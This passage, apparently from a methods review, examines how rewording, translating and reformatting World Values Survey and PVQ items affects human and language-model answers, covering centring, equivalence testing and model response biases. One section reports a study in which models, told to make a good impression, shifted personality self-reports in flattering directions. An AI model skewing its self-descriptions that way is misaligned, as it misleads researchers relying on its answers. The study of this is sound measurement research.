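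Krosnick and Alwin (1988) returned to the survey in *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*. They suspected that some respondents avoided hard choices by rating everything as equally desirable. Once they removed these people, the ratings gave much the same results as rankings usually do, and Krosnick and Alwin suggested that ranking may be the better method. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) argued instead that ratings are more valid, because people who really value two things equally can't say so in a ranking.

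In a Dutch experiment, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016, *Two of a kind*) asked 5,492 people about 17 aspects of a job on two occasions, at least two months apart. Some people answered in the same format both times, and others switched. The researchers grouped respondents with similar preferences, after allowing for some people's tendency to rate everything highly. One group cared most about the work itself, such as whether it was interesting, and another cared more about benefits such as good hours and job security. The researchers found both groups in both formats.

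Few people moved between the group that cared about the work itself and the group that cared about benefits. Among people who ranked first and rated later, 82% of those whose ratings put them in the first group had also been in it when they ranked, and 7% had been in the second.

But the importance of individual items changed. People in the benefits group ranked good pay first but rated several other aspects of a job more highly. Moors and colleagues speculate that people are reluctant to rate money above other parts of a job but don't mind admitting that it is among their top three. They also found that about one person in ten rated nearly everything alike. When ranking, these people spread across the groups in roughly the same proportions as everyone else, so the ranking seems to have produced preferences they may not have had.

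The WVS question about children's qualities is closer to a ranking because respondents can choose at most five. If a benchmark builder turns it into eleven separate statements, a language model can agree with all of them and avoid the trade-offs that the human respondents had to make.

### Subtracting a person's average

Within-person centring, the PVQ step that subtracts each person's average rating, is a compromise between the two formats. People rate the values freely, but their centred scores always add up to zero and so express priorities, as a ranking does. If rewriting an item has the same effect as adding points to the answer, centring removes some of these effects but not others. Here is an invented person who rates five values with one item each:

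| Value | Original rating (centred) | All items 1 point higher (centred) | Only security 1 point higher (centred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 (+1) | 6 (+1) | 6 (+1.8) |
| Benevolence | 5 (+1) | 6 (+1) | 5 (+0.8) |
| Self-direction | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 4 (−0.2) |
| Tradition | 3 (−1) | 4 (−1) | 3 (−1.2) |
| Power | 3 (−1) | 4 (−1) | 3 (−1.2) |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **4.2** |

If the new wording raises every answer by a point, the centred scores don't change. If it raises only the security answers, most of the error remains and the other four values appear to fall. The wording effects described so far vary widely between items, so centring will rarely remove all the distortion.

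Schwartz considers centring, or an equivalent statistical correction, essential for comparing people or groups. He argues that some people simply use the top of the scale more, and that trade-offs between values guide behavior. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that a high average can also mean that values in general strongly guide a person. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to feel a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). If this reflects a real difference between people, centring removes it. But people who choose high answers on one set of questions may also do so on another, which would produce the same correlation.

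Centring the scores can change the sign of a result. In the same data, valuing security correlated with having a sense of direction at +0.07 before centring and −0.08 after it. The first figure means that people who rate security highly report slightly more direction, and the second means that people who put security above their other values report slightly less. Both can be true, but a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the other.

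The circle of values is less sensitive to this choice. Borg and Bardi found it with and without centring, on the older questionnaire and on both the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ, although centred scores came closer to a perfect circle. In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (2021), Rudnev found in a simulation that centring generally gave more accurate value scores when a common factor affected all the answers. This supports centring if the common factor is a habit of using the scale in a certain way, but it doesn't establish whether a person's average reflects such a habit.

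ValueBench leaves this step out but could add it, because each model answers all 40 items of the PVQ. The step isn't possible for a benchmark that uses only a few of the items. Anyone who centres a model's scores also has to centre the human scores before comparing the two.

### Order, levels and trends

The broad order of values in a population usually stayed the same after these redesigns. So did the circle when people still rated each item separately, but relations between values were less stable when they ranked items instead. Levels, meaning absolute average scores, were the least stable. If a group values benevolence more than power on one version of a questionnaire, it will probably do so on a new version, especially if the gap is large, but an average benevolence score of 4.6 applies only to the version that produced it.

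A change of wording also makes trends unreliable, because trends compare levels over time. Suppose a country averaged 4.1 on conformity with the old items and 3.6 with the new ones two years later. The drop could come from a change in the country, the new wording, or both. If a random half of the later sample had answered the old items and averaged 4.0, a researcher could attribute 0.1 points of the drop to a change in the country and 0.4 to the new wording, give or take sampling error. Other countries would need their own comparisons, because the new wording might affect answers differently there.

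If a language model answers the rewritten items but people answered only the originals, a half-point gap between the model and a country could come entirely from the wording. To compare them, researchers also need a sample of people to answer the rewritten items.

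## What does translation research show about keeping a question's meaning?

Translating a survey question is one way of rewriting it. Survey researchers have worked for decades on translating questions without changing what they measure, and on checking whether they succeeded. Their methods also suit questions that benchmark builders rewrite within one language.

Under the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, translators should preserve a question's content, its format, its measurement properties (including the range of answers) and the stimulus it gives respondents. The statement "I feel very secure these days" keeps much of Q131's content but changes its format and, if presented alone, removes its four answers. A translator who made these changes while translating between English and Spanish would have written a new question.

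### How survey teams translate

The European Social Survey uses a team method called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) describes who does what.

1. At least two translators work independently, each translating the whole questionnaire from English into their mother tongue. They should live in the country where the survey will take place.
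2. The translators then meet a reviewer who knows how questionnaires work. Together they go through every item, compare the versions and agree on one.
3. An adjudicator who understands the research topic, the survey's design and both languages settles anything they can't agree on.
4. The team tries out the questionnaire before the main survey.
5. Throughout, the team records its decisions, so that analysts and later translators can see why it chose a particular wording.

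Some steps may happen more than once, because a question may need revision after a pretest or an outside check. Countries that share a language with another country may divide the questionnaire between translators to save time. The translators take alternating groups of four or five questions, rather than half the questionnaire each, so that one translator's habits don't affect a whole topic.

Dorer argues that a translator working alone, though this costs less, has nobody to discuss alternatives with and may not notice a regional expression or an idiosyncratic reading. Survey questions also need words that people use in speech, which are not always the ones they write.

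Dorer considers a well-designed source question even more important than a good translation. Before anyone translated the final questionnaire for the survey's eleventh round, researchers had interviewed people about draft questions in Austria, Hungary and Britain, tested the questions online in Lithuania and Britain, and run a pilot in Austria and Britain. Translators had also made trial translations of the drafts while the English could still change. Benchmark builders can't test and revise WVS questions this way, because the wording was fixed long before anyone thought of turning them into statements.

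The builders could adopt the rest of the procedure by having two people rewrite each question separately, then discuss the differences with someone who knows what the survey was designed to measure. Reuben and colleagues came closest to this with their panel of three reviewers. For ValueBench, GPT-4 Turbo wrote only one version of each advice-seeking question, so no one could compare two versions to find the assumptions in them.

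### Why translating back misses errors

A common alternative is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the translated questionnaire back into the original language and the researchers compare the result with the original. The method is attractive because the researchers don't need to read the other language, but nobody assesses the translation itself.

Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give three examples of checking a German translation by translating it back into English. The check revealed an error in a question about charities, where "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning" because the German version had used *Wahlkampf*. It missed an error in "I have felt downhearted and depressed", which came back as "I've felt low and depressed". The German version said *depressiv*, which suggests an illness more than a low mood, but the natural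 English translation hid the problem. The third example was a false alarm, in which "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation" although the German translation was acceptable.

In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr examined how well the method worked in the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people compared the same back-translations with the original questions, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers who checked the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had missed.

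Translation errors that go unnoticed don't always affect the answers. Researchers later applied both team translation and back-translation to the same initial German translations. Team translation removed all 29 problems they had identified, while back-translation left 22 of them in. But when the researchers gave respondents different versions of 15 items, the answers differed significantly for only five, and only one of these differences could be clearly traced to an error that back-translation had left in. So neither checking the text nor testing the answers can replace the other.

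Converting a statement back into a question has the same weakness as back-translation. Someone who saw only "I feel very secure these days" might well turn it into "How secure do you feel these days?" That question is almost identical to Q131, so comparing the two would not reveal what the statement had changed.

### Thirty-two translations of one questionnaire

Even competent translators produce versions that people answer differently. For *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026) had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate the same English questionnaire into German. Some started from scratch and others corrected a machine translation. About 250 people answered each of the 32 versions, and the researchers compared the results with those from the official translation.

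Average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Some of this must be chance. With 250 people per version, two equally good translations will often differ by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), and about one pair in twenty will differ by more than 0.18 standard deviations. But chance does not explain why social scientists who translated from scratch were more likely to produce versions with unusual results.

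Correcting a machine translation brought the answers closer to those for the official version and reduced the differences between translators. But if the translators overlooked an error the machine had made, their versions were all biased in the same direction. The same could happen when a benchmark builder has a language model rewrite hundreds of questions. The wording may be more uniform than if several people had done the work, but the questions could all share the same bias.

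### A model of an answer

To find out whether two versions of an item are equivalent, researchers need a model of how a person's value leads to an answer. The usual one is

x = τ + λη + ε

- x is the answer, such as 4 on the six-step PVQ scale.
- η (eta) is how strongly the person holds the value, which nobody can observe directly.
- λ (lambda) is the loading, or the number of points by which the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit.
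- τ (tau) is the intercept, or the expected answer of a person whose η is zero.
- ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects this answer, and averages out to zero.

The expected answer is τ + λη, so two versions have measurement equivalence if they have the same τ and the same λ.

Suppose that two groups hold a value equally strongly, with an average η of 2. The loading is 0.8 in both, but the intercept is 2.0 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. Their average answers are

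first group: 2.0 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

second group: 2.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0

A researcher who assumes the intercept is 2.0 in both groups will calculate the second group's η as (4.0 − 2.0) ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. The groups will appear to differ by half a unit in the value itself, although the whole difference comes from the item. Surveying more people makes the wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

In the simple model of acquiescence, c + (1 − c)t, the share of habitual agreers (c) is the intercept and 1 − c is the loading. Habitual agreement therefore raises the intercept and lowers the loading, and the lower loading makes groups with different opinions harder to tell apart.

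### Three levels of equivalence

Survey researchers distinguish three levels of equivalence, because some comparisons require less than others.

| Level | What has to match | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same constructs | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings (λ) | How a value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
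| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts (τ) | Average levels of the value |

Suppose trust in the police rises by 0.5 points for every unit of η in two countries, but an item's loading is 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second. If we ignore random error, trust rises by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.63 points for each point on the item in the first country, and by 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 points in the second. The value has the same effect in both countries, but it looks twice as large in the second because the item's loading is half as large there. Different intercepts don't cause this, since adding the same number to everyone's answer in a country leaves the slope unchanged.

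To test for equivalence, researchers fit the model to several groups at once. They first let each group have its own loadings and intercepts, then require equal loadings, and finally require equal intercepts too. If a requirement makes the fit much worse, they reject that level of equivalence. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and usually has to exceed 0.90.

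When some items fail equivalence tests, researchers may settle for partial equivalence. This normally requires at least two items per construct with matching loadings and, to compare averages, matching intercepts.

### Values across European countries

In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the 21-item PVQ on 39,596 people in 20 countries, using data from the first round of the European Social Survey. Answers about some neighboring values were too closely related to separate all ten values, so they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven. Based on the data, they also added five links between items and values that were not in the theory.

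With these changes, the fit index was 0.91 for both the model with the same structure in every country and the model with equal loadings. Requiring equal intercepts reduced it to 0.82. Another common index still indicated a good fit, but Davidov and colleagues rejected equal intercepts on the evidence as a whole. Researchers could therefore compare how values relate to other things across the 20 countries, but could not compare average scores on all seven values across all 20.

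Comparisons between fewer countries were sometimes possible. For Denmark and Spain, the model fit acceptably once the researchers let five of the 21 items have different intercepts. Spaniards then scored 0.91 points higher than Danes on security and 0.40 points lower on hedonism, with no difference in stimulation. All five adjusted items belonged to the merged values, which have four or five items each. Security has only two items, so if one had needed different intercepts, the single item left would have been too few for even partial equivalence. The same is true of the other two-item values.

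The result for the loadings looks less secure in later data. Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, examined ten countries or parts of countries in the second and third rounds of the same survey. They had to merge more values and found that the loadings were only partially equivalent. The intercepts were not even partially equivalent across all ten.

They then compared places in pairs to find out how much of the problem came from translation.

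| Values without partially equal intercepts | Different languages (30 pairs) | Same language (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% | 50% |
| At least two | 33% | 13% |
| Three or more | 20% | 0% |

Places with the same language did better, as expected if translation does some harm. But there were few pairs, and the same places appear repeatedly, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Countries that share a language may also have more similar cultures. Davidov and De Beuckelaer cite an earlier study that is consistent with a role for language. In a survey of a multinational's employees about their working climate, equal intercepts held across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, but not across groups of countries with different languages.

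The Dutch-speaking and English-speaking pairs always had at least partially equal intercepts, but the French-speaking and German-speaking pairs almost never had them for all the values. So people in two countries can respond differently to questions in the same language. This is just as relevant to benchmarks, because a rewritten item that works in Germany may not work in Austria.

### An error that the test cannot detect

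Equivalence tests compare the items with one another, so they can detect an item that behaves differently from the rest, but not an error that affects all the items for a value in the same way.

Suppose that a value has three items, each with a loading of 0.8, and that one group gets a version whose wording raises all three intercepts by 0.4. The answers will be exactly the same as if this group held the value half a unit more strongly:

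τ + 0.4 + 0.8η = τ + 0.8(η + 0.5)

The test will find equal loadings and equal intercepts, and the researcher will report the half-unit difference as real. If the wording had affected only one item, comparing it with the other two would have revealed the problem. In the comparison of Denmark and Spain, for example, a Spanish phrase that made both security portraits more attractive by the same amount would have gone unnoticed and become part of the 0.91-point difference.

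This matters for benchmarks because builders usually rewrite every item in the same way. If turning questions into statements raises agreement on every item, the rewritten items can pass an equivalence test even though their averages are wrong. Partial equivalence has the same weakness, because it assumes that the items consistent with each other are sound, when they may share an error.

### Changed translations and contested indices in the WVS

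A survey that runs for decades may have to choose between correcting a bad translation and keeping its answers comparable over time. The European Values Study shares many questions with the WVS. For its 2017 questionnaire, its teams translated only new questions from scratch, according to the European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation*. Questions from earlier rounds of either survey went straight to review, adjudication and pretesting.

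Translations in the WVS have changed between waves. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* summarizes an article which argues that such changes explain at least part of some large shifts in the values of several countries. Opinion may have changed in the same period, so a new translation is grounds for suspicion rather than proof. But anyone who rewrites a WVS question has to decide which wave's wording to use as the original, and in which language. An English statement may be faithful to the English question and still differ from what respondents in Vietnam or Morocco heard. (Language models can also respond differently to the same item in different languages, which adds a separate source of error.)

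Political scientists disagree about whether the WVS's main value indices need to pass an equivalence test. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that these indices are not comparable across the survey's full range of countries. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had developed them, replied that an index can be useful even if its items are related differently in different places. They would judge an index by whether countries' scores are related to things they should predict, such as how democratic a country is.

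This dispute is partly about what an index is. In the model x = τ + λη + ε, answers are effects of a value, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer note that the usual tests apply only under that assumption. Researchers can also define an index as the sum of its parts, much as a cost-of-living index adds up prices. The parts of such an index don't need a common cause, so weak correlations between them are not an objection to it.

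This is a fair reply to the objection that the items do not belong together, but it does not justify every comparison. Across 90 countries, an error of half a unit in one country's score hardly changes the correlation with democracy, but it could reverse the order of that country and the one ranked next to it. Most benchmarks that compare a language model with people also compare two individual scores, one model's average and one country's.

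### Testing a rewritten item on people

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, call for anyone who alters a test's format, instructions or language to provide a sound rationale and, when possible, empirical evidence that the scores are still reliable and the intended interpretations still valid. By this standard, a benchmark builder who rewrites a questionnaire cannot rely only on psychologists' validation of the original.

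Rewriting within one language is easier to test than translation. Danes and Spaniards answer in different languages and may also hold different values, so researchers need the model and its assumptions to tell whether a difference in answers comes from the wording or the values. A split-ballot experiment with two English versions avoids this problem because the randomly assigned groups hold the same values on average. It also detects uniform errors, which an equivalence test would miss.

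Cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood an item and arrived at an answer, are a sensible place to start. Davidov and colleagues suggest them as a supplement to statistical tests. An interviewer could ask someone who rejects "I feel very secure these days" how secure they do feel, and whether they rejected it because of "very". A few dozen interviews can reveal misunderstandings that don't show up in average answers, though they can't show how common those misunderstandings are. For example, researchers tested two German translations of a question about protecting "our national way of life" from immigration, one using the word for "culture" and the other the word for "way of living". The average answers did not differ, but people who read "culture" thought more often of language and fundamental values.

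The next step is a split-ballot experiment. The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, it is

people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% agreement takes about 385 people per version. Halving the difference to five points raises this to about 1,560.

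For Q131, the researcher could compare the share who choose "very secure" with the share who agree with "I feel very secure these days". If the true figures were 12% and 20.8%, as in the earlier calculation where one person in ten habitually agrees, about 275 people per version would be enough to detect the difference.

To show that two versions are equivalent, the researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, say five percentage points, and then check that the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If the true agreement rate is the same for both versions and near 50%, a study needs about 1,700 people per version to have an 80% chance of passing this test.

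The same people can test many items, which limits the cost for a benchmark with hundreds of them. If a computer randomly chooses a version of each item separately for every respondent, one sample of 3,400 can test several dozen items in a single questionnaire. The researcher can then expect some false alarms, since about two of 40 pairs of identical items would show a significant difference by chance.

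If each value has several items, the researcher can also fit the measurement model to the two halves. Random assignment makes the average and spread of η the same in both halves, apart from sampling error, so the researcher can set them equal in the model and compare the loadings and intercepts. A higher intercept would mean that people with the same values give higher answers to the new wording. A lower loading would mean that the new wording distinguishes less well between people with different values, which adjusting the average can't correct. The multitrait-multimethod design can also separate the effect of the format from random error.

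Finally, the researcher should check how answers to each version relate to other variables. For example, recent victims of crime should feel less secure on average. If this relation is clearly weaker for the statement than for Q131, the statement is probably a poorer measure of security, even if the averages match. Such comparisons need large samples. The researcher would need almost 1,400 people per version to have the same 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.2.

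The results apply only to the country and language of the test. In Egypt or Japan, the researcher would be testing a translation and a rewrite at once, and would have to compare the new item with the wording that respondents there answered.

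## Do language models answer a reworded item the same way?

Language models often answer a reworded item differently, and the size and direction of the change vary from model to model. This is easier to test with models than with people, who remember the version they have just answered. A language model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a researcher can give both versions to the same model many times and attribute a consistent difference to the wording.

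### Saying yes to both questions

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts that had two possible answers, wording each question in five ways. The neutral wording names both answers, for instance by asking whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void". The other four ask for a yes or no to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" These questions have correct answers and are not about values, so the results may not carry over to a values survey.

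The form of the question made a large difference in English. GPT-4o chose the first of the two neutral answers for 63% of the texts, but when asked yes or no whether that answer applied, it said yes for only 37%. The other four models also said yes less often than they had chosen that answer. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish and concluded that, in English, models tend to answer "no" whether it means disagreeing or agreeing.

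Braun's own counts cast doubt on this conclusion. In the "Do you disagree?" form, "no" stands for the first neutral answer, but Braun compares the number of "no" replies with how often models had chosen the second. A more direct check, as with a statement and its opposite in a human survey, is to add up the "yes" replies to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", which should total 100%. The English results, with each figure rounded separately, are:

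| Model | Yes, agrees | Yes, disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five models must have said yes to both questions for at least a fifth of the texts. The totals range from 85% to 134% in German and from 107% to 162% in Polish. Acquiescence produces this pattern in people. A general tendency to answer "no" would produce the opposite, so the drop from the neutral form to the yes-or-no form needs another explanation. One possibility is that the models chose one answer too often in the neutral form because Braun always listed it first.

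An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found no consistent human-like pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the study tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. But Braun points out that only 176 questions concerned acquiescence. The yes-or-no versions of these questions used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous.

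Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied the problem with moral dilemmas, which are closer to values, and ten recent models. A model may answer "no" to "Do you approve?" because of how it evaluates the action, because it favors the word "no", or because it favors whichever answer comes last. To separate these causes, Huang asked whether the model approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it, and also switched the order of "yes" and "no". If p₊ is how often a model supports the action when "yes" means support, and p₋ is how often it does so when "no" means support, then

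pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

The pull is zero for a model whose answers depend only on the dilemma. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, it was −0.91 when "yes" came first, close to the limit of −1. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to its position. With "no" first, the pull was therefore −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, so changing the order reduced it by less than half.

GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unaffected, with a pull of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied what each letter stood for, Luna favored the option that affirmed the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This pull was +0.42 and persisted with other labels. It is the closest parallel in these experiments to acquiescence in the strict sense. An opposite pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency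 to affirm in the original format.

Newer models were not consistently less biased. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but with reasoning off, the words, their position and the letters all affected its answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a bias measured at one reasoning setting will be the same at another.

### Statements and their reverses

Questionnaires with reverse-keyed items allow a similar check. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

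People who agreed more with one kind of item tended to agree less with the other. Across the five traits, the correlations between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. A model that agreed more with statements about worrying also tended to agree more with statements about staying calm.

Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the bias with two formulas. On a five-point scale, where 3 is the midpoint,

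trait = 3 + (forward average − reverse average) ÷ 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) ÷ 2 − 3

Suppose a person averages 4.0 on the forward items and 2.2 on the reverse-keyed ones. That person gets a trait score of 3.9 and a bias of 0.1. A model that averages 4.0 and 3.6 gets a trait score of 3.2 and a bias of 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would give both the same score.

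If the correlation between the two averages is r, bias accounts for (1 + r) ÷ 2 of the difference between respondents. For neuroticism, r was +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 84%. Across the five traits, the share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The most capable commercial models were less biased than the others but still more biased than people.

This makes the usual reliability index misleading. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the index reached 0.85 to 0.96 for models, which would normally count as good. On tests where half the items were reverse-keyed, it was around zero or below. The index was high on the first group of tests because the models favored one end of the scale and so gave similar answers across items.

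The PVQ is one-sided because a "like me" answer always counts toward the portrait's value. A model that answers "like me" to everything could therefore seem reliable on all ten values. Centring would remove this bias only if the bias were the same for every item. Meyer and colleagues did not test values questionnaires, so the bias may be larger or smaller on the PVQ.

### Why human corrections for acquiescence may not fit

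Balanced scales rest on the assumption that acquiescence raises answers to forward and reverse-keyed items by about the same amount. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption for models. It examined ordinary language models and "decision models" used as substitutes for survey respondents. Several decision models agreed more than people did, but almost all the extra agreement was on reverse-keyed items, and their answers to forward items were closer to human answers. Misreading reversed or negated statements would explain this better than a habit of agreeing. Four other models agreed more than people on both kinds of item.

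The difference matters for the correction. In an invented example, the correct score is 4 on a five-point scale. The balanced score is calculated by subtracting the reverse-keyed answer from 6 and averaging the result with the forward answer.

| | Forward | Reverse-keyed | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Habit of agreeing adds 0.5 to every answer | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
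| Misreading adds 1 to reverse-keyed answers only | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Balancing fully corrects the habit of agreeing, but in the last row it makes an accurate forward score worse. The bias formula gives 0.5 for both errors, so its result doesn't show which one occurred.

Misreading is not the whole explanation either. Meyer and colleagues repeated their comparison without the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, and the correlations hardly changed. They had tested different models, so each explanation may be right for some models.

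Researchers cannot correct for models' response bias by subtracting a standard amount, such as the 10% sometimes quoted for people, because some models favor the upper end of the scale and others the lower end. Meyer and colleagues argue that this does not look like the effect of training models to please users, which should push them all towards agreement. The explanations for human acquiescence, such as politeness towards an interviewer or saving effort, also do not explain why a model would favor a particular answer letter or position. To correct a model's scores, a researcher would have to measure that model's bias in the exact format of the benchmark.

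### Moving the answer options

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models WVS questions with ten kinds of change to the wording and answer options. In more than 167,000 simulated interviews, every model chose the last option disproportionately often. The last option on Q131 is "not at all secure", so this bias would make a model appear to feel less secure than it would if the options were reversed. Larger models' answers generally changed less, but all nine models were sensitive to paraphrasing and to several changes at once.

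Other studies found different preferences. *GYROval* reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the letter A in 43 models, even with the options in random order. After they corrected for order and labels, the answers came closer to random choice. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of 1,000 questions and D for 15.8%, although the sample was balanced. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. A researcher therefore has to vary the labels as well as the order.

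Reversing a numerical scale can also change a model's answer. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer as a 52-year-old man from Berlin and rate how important God is in his life. It answered 6 when 10 meant "very important". When 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale.

Kabir and colleagues compared five models' answers to ten WVS questions with those of survey respondents from three countries, giving partial credit for near misses. When they reversed the options, GPT-4's match with the United States fell from 74% to 49%, while Mistral Large 2's match with Bangladesh rose from 57% to 76%. With only ten questions, a few changed answers can shift a score considerably, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two versions.

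*Measuring the Machine* found that smaller edits, such as capitalizing "God" or spelling "organisation" with a "z", also sometimes changed models' answers. Models chose "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important" and rarely chose "rather important", whatever the question meant. To reduce such effects, the study combined answers to 6 to 20 paraphrases of each item, which helps only when the paraphrases produce different errors.

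### Statements, ratings and free text

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) comes closest to testing the rewriting that benchmark builders do. The researchers took 158 questions on gender from American opinion surveys and turned each answer option into a statement to agree or disagree with. For example, one question was whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical, and one rewritten version was how far the model agrees that men are better. The researchers also asked the questions without any answer options. They gave every version to three small models ten times and ran a similar test with 360 questions about short stories.

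In one story, a girl finds her math class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because math is too hard. Asked who is bad at math, Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" from a list of answers but said "The boy" when given no list. It strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at math. The format also changed the overall results and sometimes reversed rankings. These were small models, so the reversals may be less common among the best current ones.

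Kabir and colleagues argue for free answers because they found that models matched human answers better with fewer constraints. They removed the answer options and asked for an opinion on a proposition. One prompt demanded a clear stance, and another invited the model to express itself freely. GPT-4o then assigned each reply to an answer on the original scale. In English, the average match across all models and countries was 67% with the original options, 66% with the options reversed, 69% when the prompt demanded a stance and 70% when it did not. These gains are small compared with the changes in individual models' scores.

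The free-text version also changed the question. Survey respondents rate how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, while the proposition is "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone who rejects it could hold any position from 1 to 9, and GPT-4o had to infer which one from the rest of the reply. The researchers checked 200 replies and agreed with about 96% of GPT-4o's classifications. Even so, part of the difference between the versions may come from the extreme wording rather than the freedom to write.

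Free text agrees better with ratings when the content stays the same. Huang described two courses of action and asked models to state a decision in their own words, then had another model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored. Across models and settings, the median correlation between these decisions and the models' ratings of the same actions was 0.87. The ratings were also fairly stable. Estimates from 24 differently worded scales typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the pulls in two-option questions reached about 0.9. In STONIC, another benchmark, however, a model's PVQ answers barely predicted its free-text responses to everyday situations.

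### Answers that make a good impression

Balancing the items does not correct another source of error, the tendency to give admirable answers. A model that always does this will agree with statements about being kind and reject statements about being unkind, as a kind person would.

To study this tendency, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, wrote descriptions of 50 invented people with known personality profiles. Nine models answered a personality questionnaire as each person, once under instructions to be honest and once to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the difference as

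effect = average change in score ÷ standard deviation of the changes

With ordinary rating scales, the models' scores depended heavily on whether the prompt called for honesty or a good impression. When it called for a good impression, every model's scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 changes were statistically significant.

Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. Each pair combined statements about different traits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the nine models, had rated almost equally desirable. The models indicated which statement fitted the person better, and by how much. Because neither answer was clearly more flattering, the instruction to impress had much less effect, and only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant.

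The pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did, although the correlations mostly stayed above 0.5. Part of this loss may come from the pairs producing 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment measured how models answer when told to impress, so it does not show how much they flatter themselves without that instruction.

Matched pairs could suit values questionnaires, because most values sound desirable and a model can endorse nearly all of them. Pairing would force the model to choose, much as ranking does for people. It would also change the items again, so the scores could not replace ratings on the original scale.

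### Asking in another language

Asking an item in another language changes the model's input and can also introduce differences in translation. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) gave ten models 63 items from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages. Some prompts asked for a general human perspective, and others asked for a particular country's perspective. The study collected 332,640 responses.

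Both the language and the requested perspective changed the answers. Asking a model to answer as a Brazilian, for example, brought it closer to Brazilian survey answers than asking in Portuguese did. Doing both brought it no closer than asking for the Brazilian perspective in English. Whatever the prompt, all ten models still remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

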